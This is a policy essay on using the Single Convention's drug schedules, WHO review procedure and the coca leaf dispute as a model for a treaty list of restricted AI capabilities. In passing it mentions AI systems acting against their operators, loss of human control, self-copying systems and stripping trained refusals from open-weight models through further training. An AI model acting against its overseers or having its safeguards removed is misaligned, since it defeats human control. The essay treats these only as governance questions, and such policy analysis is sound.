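# Drug Scheduling under the Single Convention as a Model for a List of Restricted AI Capabilities

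## The drug schedules and the idea of a similar list for AI

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 is the central treaty of international drug control. Its parties undertake to limit opium, coca, cannabis and well over a hundred other drugs to medical and scientific use. The drugs are listed in four annexed schedules, and a drug's schedule determines which controls apply to it. A United Nations commission can add a drug to a schedule, move it between schedules or remove it, all without renegotiating the treaty. Officials call this scheduling. A comparable procedure for artificial intelligence would maintain a capability list, meaning a standing international list of things AI systems can do that states have agreed to restrict. No such list exists, and there appears to be no developed proposal to model one on the drug treaty.

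### One treaty in place of nine

Boister, in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2023), a legal history for the United Nations, counts nine earlier agreements on narcotics, six from 1912 to 1936 and three protocols from 1946, 1948 and 1953. Together they worked badly because not every state belonged to every treaty, four international bodies shared the administration, and most controls did not cover the growing of opium poppies, coca and cannabis.

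Work on a single replacement began in 1948 and went through three drafts. The third would have let an international body prohibit the most dangerous drugs even for medical purposes, and impose embargoes on states that broke the rules. Delegates from 73 states met in New York in early 1961. They dropped the power to prohibit because such drugs might still have medical or scientific uses, and the power to impose embargoes because governments guarded their sovereignty. The treaty they adopted was a compromise between countries that grew the raw materials, countries that manufactured drugs, and countries that had no stake in the trade and wanted strict control. It entered into force on 13 December 1964, after forty ratifications, according to the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation. A 1972 protocol amended it.

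The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) has two aims that are in tension. In its preamble, the parties recognise that narcotic drugs are indispensable for relieving pain, and also that addiction is "a serious evil for the individual". *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), similarly gives the goals as preventing abuse and ensuring that drugs are available for medicine and science. How well states have balanced the two is disputed. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014), a briefing that favours reform, argues that governments have historically put restriction first. On paper, at least, the schedules require states to control the listed drugs, not to ban all use of them.

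### The four schedules

Schedule I is the standard category. It holds drugs, such as morphine, that are highly addictive and liable to abuse, or that are convertible into such drugs. Nearly all the controls apply to them, including government licences, permits for each import and export, and yearly estimates of how much each country needs.

Schedule II holds drugs that carry less risk of abuse and have wider medical use, and its controls are somewhat lighter. Codeine is the best-known entry. The United Nations' *Schedules of the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961* (2024) lists ten drugs in Schedule II as of June 2024.

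Schedule III instead lists preparations, which are medicines that combine a controlled drug with other ingredients. Codeine is in Schedule II, but a codeine medicine falls under Schedule III if it contains other ingredients, has no more than 100 milligrams of codeine per dose and, in undivided form, has a concentration of no more than 2.5 per cent. According to UK government guidance, these preparations are exempt from several controls, including those on international trade and the requirement to report how much a country manufactures and consumes.

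From strictest to least strict, the schedules run IV, I, II, III. Every drug in Schedule IV must also be in Schedule I, and the second listing marks it as particularly harmful and rarely useful in medicine. In June 2024, Schedule IV contained heroin and seventeen other drugs, most of them chemical relatives of the synthetic opioid fentanyl. The treaty encourages states to adopt any special measures they think necessary for these drugs, up to prohibition where a state judges that its own conditions call for it.

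Morphine, codeine (methylmorphine) and heroin (diacetylmorphine) are closely related chemically, yet they are under three different levels of control. A drug's level depends on how dangerous and how medically useful it is, not just on its chemical family.

### How grading began

The earliest drug treaties did not sort drugs into grades. The Hague Convention of 1912 applied the same controls to every drug it covered. Under its 1925 successor, the Health Committee of the League of Nations could make binding exemptions for harmless preparations, but it could only recommend adding a new drug, and each state was free to ignore the recommendation (UNODC, 1951). Some of those exemptions have lasted. The committee exempted Dover's powder, an old remedy containing ten per cent opium, at the end of the 1920s, and the mixture is still in Schedule III.

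In the early 1920s, lawful factories in western and central Europe steadily supplied morphine, heroin and cocaine to the illegal market (UNODC, 1964). When governments met in 1931 to limit manufacture to medical and scientific needs, they had to decide whether every drug should face the same controls.

Germany, then the leading manufacturer of codeine, argued that the drug was safer than opium or heroin and refused to sign a treaty that restricted them all equally. The other governments gave way, and Hallam and colleagues trace the principle of scheduling to the compromise that followed. Group I contained morphine, heroin, cocaine and similar drugs, and Group II contained codeine and ethylmorphine. According to the US State Department's *Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs* (1931), governments could report imports and exports of Group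 II drugs once a year instead of every quarter, and a summary was enough to support their estimates of need for these drugs.

Germany was protecting an industry, but its pharmacological point has held up, since codeine is still in the lighter schedule today. Grading also kept the most important producer in the treaty in exchange for weaker rules on one product.

Article 11 of the 1931 treaty also set out an early procedure for new drugs, which was tougher than what came later. Nobody could trade in a new product made from the main alkaloids of opium or coca until a government was satisfied that it had medical or scientific value. A government that allowed the trade had to notify the League. The Health Committee then decided whether the product was addictive or convertible into something addictive. If it was only convertible, a panel of three experts chose its group. States had to apply the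 matching controls as soon as they received the decision, without a vote of governments, although any party could later ask for a revision.

The procedure covered only derivatives of two plants, so it did not apply to the growing number of synthetic drugs that chemists were producing by the 1940s. The 1948 protocol closed that gap by letting World Health Organization (WHO) experts place any substance under control if they found it addictive or convertible into an addictive product. The Single Convention kept the expert review but gave the final decision to governments.

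### The bodies that run the system, and two later treaties

Four bodies matter for what follows.

- The Expert Committee (in full, the WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence) is a group of independent specialists whom WHO convenes to review substances. It advises on whether a substance belongs on a schedule and on which one.
- The Commission (the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs) has 53 member states and votes on WHO's recommendations.
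- The UN Economic and Social Council, which set up the Commission in 1946, can confirm, alter or reverse a scheduling decision if a party to the treaty asks for a review. Its ruling is final.
- The Narcotics Board (the International Narcotics Control Board) consists of thirteen independent experts and monitors how states carry out the drug treaties. It has no vote on what enters the schedules.

In March 2026 the Commission accepted the Expert Committee's advice on two nitazenes, potent synthetic opioids that had turned up in falsified medicines, and placed both in Schedule I (WHO, 2026). The new controls took effect on 29 May, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026).

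Two later treaties complement the Single Convention. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers drugs such as amphetamines and LSD, and has four schedules. The 1988 convention against illicit traffic adds two tables of precursors, the chemicals that illicit manufacturers use to make drugs.

The 1971 treaty exists partly because the 1961 schedules were not extended to stimulants and hallucinogens. Some delegates in 1961 had wanted to control these drugs, but others objected that the treaty would become too complex. Later attempts inside the Commission also met opposition, so governments had to hold another full conference. According to Hallam and colleagues, a drug must in practice have effects like those of morphine, cocaine or cannabis to enter the 1961 schedules. A revisable list can therefore add new items of a kind the treaty already covers, but a new kind of danger may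 still need a new treaty.

### Why a revisable list appeals to people who want limits on AI

The comparison uses three terms. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or if the system acts against its operators' wishes. One example is helping someone make a biological weapon. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Developers or outside testers usually run it before or soon after release.

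International law barely covers any of these. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. Its risk provisions apply to AI systems in general and do not address the capabilities of general-purpose models, so states that sign it take on no duties specific to those models.

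A treaty that named particular capabilities would become outdated as the technology changed, because treaty texts are hard to amend. An amendment to the Single Convention needs either a proposal to which no party objects or a new conference, and the 1972 protocol was adopted at a conference. The drafters of 1961 put the lasting obligations in the articles and listed the substances they apply to in the schedules, which can be changed faster. The two nitazenes came under control less than three months after the Commission's vote.

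The same division applied to AI would let states settle once what a listing entails, which might be testing before release, a licence, or tighter security around the model. This is an inference from the treaty's design, since the drug sources do not discuss AI. States could leave the entries to later decisions, as capability evaluations reveal new dangers or show that old fears were exaggerated. Grading the entries would also help, since a government with a large AI industry might accept light duties for most listed capabilities and strict ones for a few, much as Germany did in 1931.

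The drug system itself may not be this flexible in practice. Hallam and colleagues report that by 2014 many governments already found scheduling too slow and cumbersome for the market in new synthetic drugs, and AI changes faster than that market.

### Wilson's treaty and the usual precedents

The closest forerunner of a capability list is the treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI that Grant Wilson outlined in 2013 in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. He wanted the treaty to be flexible enough to cover further technologies without negotiating a new legal instrument each time. The drug schedules are attractive for the same reason.

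Wilson's design centres on an expert body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. If the body found that the available information gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded an acceptable level, every party to the treaty would have to regulate the technology, or prohibit it until further research had clarified the risk. Those who wanted to continue would then bear the burden of rebutting the concern. States could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote, and they would vote on any expert proposal to bring a new technology under the treaty.

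Wilson modeled his treaty on two environmental agreements, the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer and CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. CITES uses graded lists, as the drug treaties do, but Wilson did not build on the drug treaties themselves. An important difference is that his treaty would bind governments to an expert finding unless they voted against it, while under the Single Convention an expert recommendation takes effect only if governments vote for it.

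That is closer to the 1931 arrangement, when the Health Committee's decision took effect without a vote. But the Health Committee only had to decide whether a product from one of two plants was addictive or convertible into something that was. Wilson's experts would have to judge what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable across three broad fields, often without data, so states have more reason to want a vote on it. His plan also regulates technologies, whereas a capability list would have to identify particular things an AI system can do.

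Later writers on AI governance have mostly looked elsewhere for precedents. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) surveyed 49 proposals for new international bodies and found that many called for some version of an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Other popular models were the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Maas and Villalobos list bans, export-control lists and licensing regimes among the usual tools of institutions that enforce restrictions. Drug control uses close equivalents of all three, but they do not name the drug treaties among either the common or the neglected precedents for such institutions.

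The omission may be accidental, since many people who write about AI governance come to it from arms control. It may also reflect a wider doubt about borrowing from existing institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many scholars think it inappropriate to replicate any single existing institution for AI. That objection also applies to the drug treaties, and it is a good reason to examine scheduling one step at a time, since some steps may transfer to AI even if the whole system does not.

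## The tests a drug must meet, and possible tests for an AI capability

Article 3 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) contains the tests for adding a substance to the schedules. The Commission can permanently add a substance only after WHO finds that it passes at least one of them. The tests determine what kinds of danger the schedules can cover, and a list of AI capabilities would need equivalent tests.

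### The tests in Article 3

A substance passes the similarity test if WHO finds that its liability to abuse and its ill effects resemble those of drugs already in Schedule I or II. It passes the convertibility test if it can be converted into a drug, which the treaty defines as any substance in those two schedules. Most listings are based on similarity, which a 2003 WHO committee report described as essentially the criterion for narcotic drugs.

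The treaty sets no minimum for how close the resemblance must be or how easy the conversion. WHO's reviewers have a fuller definition of convertibility, which appears in the WHO findings reprinted in a US Food and Drug Administration notice, *International Drug Scheduling; Convention on Psychotropic Substances; Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2026). The process must be easy enough, and the yield high enough, to make conversion "practicable and profitable" for a clandestine manufacturer. Even with this definition, the Expert Committee complained in the early 2000s that it lacked guidance on whether a substance convertible into a narcotic belongs under the 1961 treaty or among the precursors in the 1988 treaty, according to a WHO paper for its Executive Board.

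A drug in Schedule I also goes into Schedule IV if WHO finds it particularly liable to abuse and to cause harm, and if it lacks "substantial therapeutic advantages not possessed by substances other than drugs in Schedule IV". A dangerous drug can therefore be useful and still go into Schedule IV, unless it offers patients a substantial benefit that no drug outside that schedule offers. Heroin is an effective painkiller, for example, but morphine also relieves severe pain and is not in Schedule IV. Article 3 mentions medical benefit nowhere else, although WHO's reviewers record therapeutic uses for every substance they examine.

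A medicine that contains a controlled drug qualifies for the light controls of Schedule III only if WHO finds that the medicine is not liable to abuse, that it cannot cause ill effects, and that nobody could readily recover the drug from it.

Article 3 allows the Commission to remove a drug from a schedule if WHO recommends it, but sets no test for that recommendation.

### A substance that met both tests

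In November 2016 the Expert Committee reviewed butyrfentanyl, a close chemical relative of fentanyl that clandestine laboratories were making. Its finding is one paragraph in WHO's *Extract from the Report of the 38th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2016). On the similarity test, the committee found that butyrfentanyl's liability to abuse and ill effects were similar to those of morphine and fentanyl, both in Schedule I. On the convertibility test, it noted that butyrfentanyl can be turned into fentanyl. It also recorded that people had died from using butyrfentanyl and that the substance had no known therapeutic use.

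The committee concluded that butyrfentanyl met both conditions and recommended Schedule I. But the last line of the recommendation cites only similarity, so the conversion into fentanyl seems to have been supporting evidence. Another synthetic opioid on the same agenda, U-47700, qualified on similarity alone.

For both drugs, the committee also found enough evidence that abuse was, or was likely to become, a public health and social problem. Article 3 does not require this finding. The requirement comes from the 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances, where it can decide whether a drug is controlled. At the same meeting, the committee declined to recommend control of JWH-073, a synthetic cannabinoid that shares some effects with a drug already listed under the 1971 treaty, because the data did not directly link its abuse to public health and social problems. Under the wording of the Single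 Convention, similar effects might have been enough.

The similarity test is useful because it lets experts act on limited evidence. When the committee reviewed the two nitazenes that entered Schedule I in 2026, it knew of no controlled studies of dependence on either, in animals or in people. But it knew that both act strongly on the same receptor in the nervous system as morphine and fentanyl, and it inferred that they would cause similar dependence. The convertibility test added little support, because the committee thought that someone could in theory convert one of the two into a controlled substance, but nobody had demonstrated it.

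### How an early mistake spreads

The similarity test is only as reliable as the assessments of the drugs used for comparison. In practice those drugs are morphine, cocaine and cannabis, which governments brought under control long before WHO had its present review procedure. Hallam and colleagues reported in 2014 that WHO had not reviewed heroin since 1949, or cannabis and coca leaf since 1965. In 2016 the Expert Committee acknowledged that cannabis had never been through either stage of its formal review.

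Suppose governments overestimated the danger of one of these drugs when they first listed it. WHO might then find that a new substance resembles that drug and recommend control. Once scheduled, the new substance could serve as the comparison for the next one. Even if each comparison were accurate, every listing in the series would depend on the original mistake, and Article 3 does not require anyone to go back and check the first listing.

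The problem is least serious for opioids. People had died from using butyrfentanyl and U-47700, so the committee had reason to worry about both without any comparison. It is more serious for milder substances, where a resemblance to cannabis or coca may be the main reason for control.

The reference drugs also leave gaps. Hallam and colleagues point out that the system's founders never classed alcohol or tobacco as drugs, because both were culturally accepted in Europe and the United States. A new substance with the effects of alcohol would therefore resemble no drug in the 1961 schedules, however harmful it was.

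### The coca leaf review

WHO's recent review of coca leaf is the most contested use of the convertibility test. Many people in the Andes chew the leaves or drink them as tea for a mild stimulant effect. The leaves of cultivated varieties contain 0.11 to 1.02 per cent cocaine by dry weight. WHO's experts discussed coca chewing in 1952 and 1954 and concluded that it was a form of addiction, and the 1961 treaty put the leaf in Schedule I.

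In 1992, a preliminary review by a WHO committee found that coca leaf belonged in Schedule I because cocaine is readily extractable from it. The committee also wondered whether banning traditional plant products caused social problems that outweighed the health benefits, and it recommended research. The resulting study concluded in 1995 that traditional use appeared to have no negative health effects. According to Martin Jelsma of the Transnational Institute, a prominent critic of the leaf's listing, American threats to cut WHO's funding prevented the study's publication (*The World Health Organization coca review*, 2026).

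In June 2023 Bolivia requested a new review, and Colombia endorsed the request a year later. Four teams of outside academics spent more than a year reviewing the scientific literature, and said it "did not reveal evidence of clinically meaningful public health harms" from using coca leaf. Their draft, WHO's *Coca leaf* (2025), reports low acute toxicity in animals and no fatal overdoses from traditional use. It also finds no significant potential for dependence or abuse, although the studies were limited. *WHO review* (Busby, 2025), a news report based on an advance copy, adds that the draft associated official coca control strategies with "substantial public health harms".

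The Expert Committee met in Geneva from 20 to 22 October 2025. Its recommendation to keep coca leaf in Schedule I was public by 2 December, and the International Drug Policy Consortium protested in *WHO upholds coca leaf ban, defying evidence and ignoring Indigenous rights* (2025). The Commission did not have to vote on the matter in March 2026 because WHO had proposed no change.

The committee's report, which the FDA reprinted, gives two grounds for the decision. One is that coca leaf is convertible into cocaine. The committee conceded that, chemically, making cocaine from the leaf is an extraction rather than a conversion, but it applied WHO's guidance, which defines convertibility by ease, yield and profit. Making coca paste and purifying cocaine from it require no special expertise or equipment. The report's figures imply that a hectare of coca bushes yields a little over five kilograms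 of cocaine hydrochloride a year. The committee reasoned that making cocaine from coca leaf met the criterion because the treaty lists the two as separate substances.

The other ground is the state of the cocaine market. Global cocaine production rose by 34 per cent in 2023, and the committee considered that weakening the controls on coca leaf could pose "an especially serious risk to public health".

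The committee judged that chewing coca leaf or drinking it as tea did not appear to pose a particularly serious public health risk, though it noted that long-term safety is not well documented. Some of its evidence was less reassuring than the academics' conclusion. In a study of more than 1,300 people who chewed coca, 2.3 per cent of those who had ever chewed it met a standard criterion for dependence. Chewing can also produce blood levels of cocaine that overlap with those from inhaling or injecting the drug. Even so, the committee did not base its recommendation on similarity. Coca leaf had entered Schedule I because WHO considered chewing it an addiction, and it stayed there because cocaine is easy to make from it.

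In *Coca Chronicles*, Jelsma and Walsh reject both grounds. They argue that a convertible substance is one whose molecules a chemist can change into those of a listed drug. Extracting cocaine leaves its molecules unchanged, as the academics' draft noted. The few substances listed for convertibility fit this reading, such as thebaine, which comes from some opium poppies and can be converted into morphine. Jelsma and Walsh add that the 1992 review of coca relied on ease of extraction, but that the committee never used it to recommend listing other plants, such as khat and kratom.

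When the Commission met in December 2025, WHO's representatives appealed to the spirit of the treaty, arguing that anything people can easily change into something dangerous belongs on the schedule, whatever the process. WHO's guidance does call for reviews consistent with "the letter and the spirit" of the drug treaties (WHO (2010)). Jelsma and Walsh have the better argument about past practice, but WHO's argument about the treaty's purpose is reasonable, since it makes no difference to a cocaine producer whether the process counts as conversion or extraction.

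Their objection to the second ground is stronger. Other articles of the Single Convention control coca bush cultivation, and the 1988 treaty also covers illicit cocaine production. These controls would remain if the leaf were removed from Schedule I, and the committee did not explain why removing it would make cocaine easier to produce. Jelsma and Walsh also doubt that legal coca products would be a worthwhile source of cocaine. They calculate that making a kilogram would take about 700,000 coca tea bags, costing almost $90,000 at Colombian retail prices. The wholesale price of a kilogram of cocaine in Europe is about $20,000.

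They also fault the treaty because Schedule I does not distinguish harmful drugs from harmless substances that can be converted into them. Both are subject to the same limits, including the restriction to medical and scientific use.

### A similarity test for AI capabilities

Under a similarity test inferred from the treaty's wording, an AI capability would qualify for the list if experts found it as harmful as one already listed. If the original list included giving a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon, comparable help with a chemical weapon might qualify, provided the likely harm was similar. The treaty's word "abuse" would need a broader replacement, because some capabilities are dangerous when a system acts against its operators' wishes, even if nobody is misusing it.

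Wilson's proposal required experts to judge how much risk is acceptable. With a comparison test, they would only have to decide whether a new danger was as great as one that states had already agreed to restrict.

But the comparison would be harder for AI capabilities than for opioids. The committee could predict the effects of the new nitazenes because they act on the same receptor as morphine. AI capabilities have no such common mechanism. The ability to break into computer networks and the ability to manipulate people have little in common except the amount of damage they could do. Experts would have to estimate that damage, often before any had occurred, and they might not be able to measure the capability at all.

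A mistaken early listing could lead to others, as it can in the drug schedules. For example, states might list a capability after a model gave alarming answers in a test, and experts might later realise that the same information was in ordinary textbooks. As long as the entry remained, a new capability would only have to be as harmful as that one to be listed. States could reduce this risk by adopting two requirements that the Single Convention lacks. They could review every original entry under current rules before using it as a comparison, and set an expiry date on each review.

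The original list might also have gaps, like the omission of alcohol from the drug schedules. Governments would be tempted to leave out capabilities they use themselves, such as surveillance or military hacking. Similar capabilities proposed for restriction later would then resemble nothing on the list.

### A convertibility test for AI models

An AI equivalent of the convertibility test would cover any model that someone could cheaply modify to gain a listed capability. It would matter most for openly downloadable models. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further or connect it to other software, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Depending on what counts as cheap, the test could cover most openly downloadable models, including many that nobody has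 used to cause harm.

The dispute over coca leaf would recur with AI models. Some models have a dangerous capability, but their developers have trained them to refuse requests to use it. Removing the refusals is like extracting cocaine from a leaf. Other models lack the capability until someone adds it through further training, which is closer to chemical conversion. Jelsma and Walsh's reading of convertibility would cover only the added training, while WHO's would cover both. An AI treaty should specify which reading applies. It could also state that a model that refuses to use a capability still has it, so such models would need no conversion test.

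WHO's fuller definition would be more useful than "convertible" alone. Ease would mean how much skill and computing power the modification takes, yield would mean how well the modified model performs, and profit would mean how the modification compares with other ways of getting the same help. Few people would extract cocaine from tea bags if it cost several times the market price, and a modification that costs more than a ready-made alternative similarly adds little danger. But modifying a model gets cheaper as training methods and computers improve, so a model that was not convertible on its release could become convertible a year later.

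Copying Article 3 word for word could also let the list of restricted models keep growing. The treaty counts every substance in Schedules I and II as a drug, including those listed only because they are convertible into another drug. If an AI treaty did the same, any model convertible into a listed model could be listed too.

Article 2 of the Single Convention suggests a way to keep the test narrow. It asks states to supervise, as far as practicable, substances that are outside the treaty but useful for making illicit drugs. An AI treaty could similarly call for light monitoring of most openly downloadable models and keep strict controls for models that already have a listed capability. That would avoid the flaw Jelsma and Walsh see in Schedule I, which places the same limits on harmful substances and on those that can merely be converted into them.

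The treaty also excludes coca leaf from control once all the cocaine and related compounds have been removed. A similar exemption could apply to a model if its developer had removed the dangerous capability and nobody could cheaply restore it. Developers would then have a reason to work on lasting removal, though it is unclear how often they could achieve it.

The test for Schedule IV would need less adjustment. The strictest part of a capability list would contain especially dangerous capabilities whose benefits are available in a safer way. For example, a model that can help design viruses might speed up vaccine research, so experts would ask whether scientists could do the same work with a safer, more specialised tool.

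### Criteria already in use for AI

Companies, regulators and campaigners have already written criteria for deciding which AI dangers deserve special treatment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, has five conditions for tracking a category of risk, which means testing models for it and preparing safeguards:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
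- Tests can measure the capability closely enough to indicate the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- The danger is new, in that people could not cause the same harm at the same scale or cost without advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

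Using these conditions, the 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI applies the conditions to each category separately, so a mistake about one does not carry over to the others. The condition about new dangers resembles the Schedule IV test, since both involve a comparison with the available alternatives. The condition about measurement makes sense for a company planning its tests, but it would be risky in a treaty, where a dangerous capability could stay off the list simply because nobody had found a way to test for it. OpenAI can also rewrite the conditions, which it applies to its own models.

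The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess if they sign its safety chapter. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The four risks could serve as headings for a capability list, but the code sets no common threshold for deciding which models belong under each heading, because it lets developers define their own levels of acceptable risk.

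The AI Act contains a kind of similarity test. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The comparison stays current because the most advanced models keep changing, unlike the reference drugs of 1961. But it measures how advanced a model is, not how dangerous it is. Read literally, the definition would stop covering a model once its competitors moved far enough ahead, even though the model had become no safer.

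The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public appeal launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must not cross. Its organisers suggest examples, such as bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human approval. Governments could draw on these for the first entries of a capability list, but the call has no general test for deciding what to add later.

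OpenAI's conditions are the closest of these to a usable legal test, because an outside committee could gather evidence on each one and reach a finding. An independent body would have to apply them, and the treaty would have to set the definition of severe harm. The treaty would also need a different rule for capabilities whose dangers nobody can yet measure. It could restrict such a capability if it were similar to a listed one that experts had recently reviewed.

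## The expert committee and the evidence it needs

The Expert Committee does the scientific work behind WHO's finding that a substance meets one of the tests in Article 3. Its rules, which WHO's Executive Board adopted in January 2010, cover what reviewers should read, who may supply it and who may attend the meeting. An AI committee could borrow many of these rules, but it would have much less independent evidence to read.

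### How a review works

Any party to the treaty can start a review by notifying the UN Secretary-General that it wants the schedules changed. According to UNODC, the notification should include the substance's chemical formula and supporting material such as statistics or clinical results. The Secretary-General sends it to the other parties, the Commission and WHO. WHO can also start a review itself. Its staff routinely collect data on substances that people abuse or might abuse.

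Some substances first go through a pre-review, which WHO staff, a committee member or an organisation attending as an observer can propose. The committee reads a brief summary and decides only whether the substance needs a full assessment. It cannot change the substance's legal status at this stage.

The full assessment is called a critical review. Under WHO's 2010 guidance, one begins when:

- a party to the treaty sends a notification about the substance;
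- the Commission asks for a review;
- a pre-review concludes that one is necessary; or
- WHO learns that clandestine manufacturers are making a substance that is especially dangerous and has no recognised medical use.

The committee reviewed coca leaf because Bolivia asked it to. The two nitazenes added to Schedule I in 2026 probably qualified as dangerous clandestine products, since WHO staff described them that way at the October 2025 meeting, according to CND Blog (2025), which reports on UN drug meetings. A substance of this kind goes back to a pre-review if any government later confirms a medical use for it.

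WHO staff then assemble a document with up to nineteen headings. The chemical part covers how people make the substance and how easily they could convert it into a controlled drug. The medical part covers pharmacology, toxicology, the potential for dependence and abuse, and therapeutic uses, including whether the substance is on WHO's list of essential medicines. Other headings cover industrial use, actual abuse and the harm it causes, legal production and trade, illicit manufacture and trafficking, and existing controls and their effects.

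Much of this information comes from governments, because WHO sends a questionnaire to every health ministry. The replies can be decisive. When the committee reviewed the anaesthetic ketamine in 2006, 70 of the 74 countries that answered reported using it in medicine, which weighed against control. But many countries never answer, so the replies may poorly reflect abuse worldwide.

Two experts from WHO's advisory panels check the draft and assess the strength of its evidence. Committee members receive the papers at least thirty days before they meet, and WHO posts the papers online. For the 2025 meeting, WHO also recruited authors through an open call and invited public comments on their drafts.

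Outsiders can present data and answer questions at a separate information meeting, but the committee deliberates in private. It first considers whether a substance meets the criteria of the 1961 treaty, and considers the 1971 treaty only if the substance does not. Members try to agree unanimously, and a member who disagrees can ask for a statement in the report. Their conclusions go to WHO's Director-General, who makes the formal recommendation to the UN.

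The committee last met from 19 to 22 October 2026. WHO invited outsiders to a virtual session on the first day and accepted written statements until three days before that session (*Forty-ninth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence*, 2026). The agenda, listed in WHO's *49th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents*, had critical reviews of three synthetic opioids and two benzodiazepines (a family of sedatives), and pre-reviews of etomidate and medetomidine, both anaesthetics with legitimate uses. WHO chose the new drugs partly with data from a UN early-warning system that tracks findings from laboratories and toxicologists, according to UNODC (2026).

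### Who sits on the committee

The Director-General chooses the members and decides how many to invite to each meeting. The guidance recommends meeting at least every second year, and the committee has recently met every year. Members need a strong scientific record in a relevant field, such as pharmacology, epidemiology or public health administration. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers, and must declare possible conflicts of interest. Scientists from industry can advise WHO's working groups but cannot take part in the committee's meeting.

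The committee's report on its June 2012 meeting, published by WHO, shows the kinds of interests that members and advisers declare. The co-chair ran a hospice association that campaigned for easier access to opioid painkillers. One adviser was a paid member of a safety board at Covidien, a healthcare company, and had consulted for the drug company Pfizer. Neither declaration led to an exclusion. Observers did not have to declare anything, although one represented the World Self-Medication Industry, a trade association. An AI committee would need a stricter rule for observers, because a few companies would have large sums at stake in its conclusions.

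Because the Director-General selects each committee, its expertise can vary from one meeting to the next. A palliative care specialist co-chaired the 2012 committee. The committee that reviewed the painkiller tramadol in November 2018 had no such specialist, according to the International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network that favours reform. In *Strengthening the role of the World Health Organization in global drug policy* (2019), IDPC also complains that the committee usually lacks experts on human rights and broader public health. Jelsma makes a similar complaint about the fourteen medical experts who considered coca leaf in 2025, none of whom came from the Andes or specialised in the plant.

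An AI treaty could reduce this problem by listing the kinds of expertise every committee must include. In addition to computer scientists, a review of an AI's ability to help with biological weapons would need biologists who know which steps are difficult in practice, and a review of its ability to hack would need people who defend real networks.

### Funding and the six-year gap

WHO set up a Programme on Substance Abuse in 1990 with six staff. Hallam and colleagues report that by 2014 it had only one, shared with another part of WHO. The Expert Committee did not meet between 2006 and 2012. Some governments in the Commission criticised WHO for failing to convene it, apparently unaware that WHO lacked the money.

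In 2012 the Commission called on WHO to resume its reviews and invited countries to pay for them. The delay had left some evidence out of date. When the committee met that June to reconsider GHB, a sedative, it relied on a questionnaire WHO had sent in 2008. Only 51 countries, about a quarter of WHO's membership, had answered it.

The committee recovered, and IDPC counted seven meetings in the decade to 2019. But its funding is still vulnerable to WHO's wider budget problems. In February 2026 the Director-General told WHO's Executive Board that "significant cuts to our funding" had forced the organisation to reduce its workforce the previous year (Mishra, 2026, *Global health systems ‘at risk’ as funding cuts bite, warns WHO*). The committee still met in October 2025 and October 2026 despite those cuts.

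The Single Convention contributes to the problem because Article 6 makes the UN pay for the Commission and the Narcotics Board but not for WHO's reviews. The Commission cannot change the 1961 schedules without a WHO recommendation, so the schedules stop changing when the committee stops meeting. If an AI treaty had the same gap, governments that oppose new restrictions could block them by withholding money from the experts, without having to win a vote. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the committee's budget and a minimum number of meetings. A compulsory fee on AI developers could supply the money, provided the developers had no say in how the committee spent it.

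### The unpublished cocaine study

In 1992 WHO's drug programme and a UN crime research institute began what they called the largest study of cocaine use ever. More than forty researchers took part, according to *Drugs & Conflict* (2003), a Transnational Institute paper series. WHO announced the results in March 1995 and circulated a summary at the Commission's meeting that month. The summary reported no negative health effects from traditional coca use and said that occasional cocaine use does not typically lead to even minor physical or social problems. It also criticised governments for relying too heavily on punishment.

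Two months later the American delegate, Neil Boyer, raised the study at WHO's annual assembly. According to WHO's *Forty-eighth World Health Assembly* (1995), he argued that funds for WHO's drug programmes "should be curtailed" if their work failed to reinforce proven methods of drug control. He also asked WHO to dissociate itself from the study's conclusions. An official from the Director-General's office defended the study as important and objective, but said it expressed the views of its experts and that WHO still supported the existing scheduling. He added that WHO did not intend to publish the report "as such", because the wording could cause misunderstanding.

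The Transnational Institute (TNI) later published the material. TNI says in *The WHO Cocaine Project* that the assembly had decided to ban publication, but the official record shows only an exchange between Boyer and the WHO official, with no vote. Boyer also had a reasonable complaint about quality control, since WHO had released the summary before the full results had gone through its usual review. He asked for a proper peer review, and the official said that WHO would consider one. The review never took place because those involved could not agree on reviewers.

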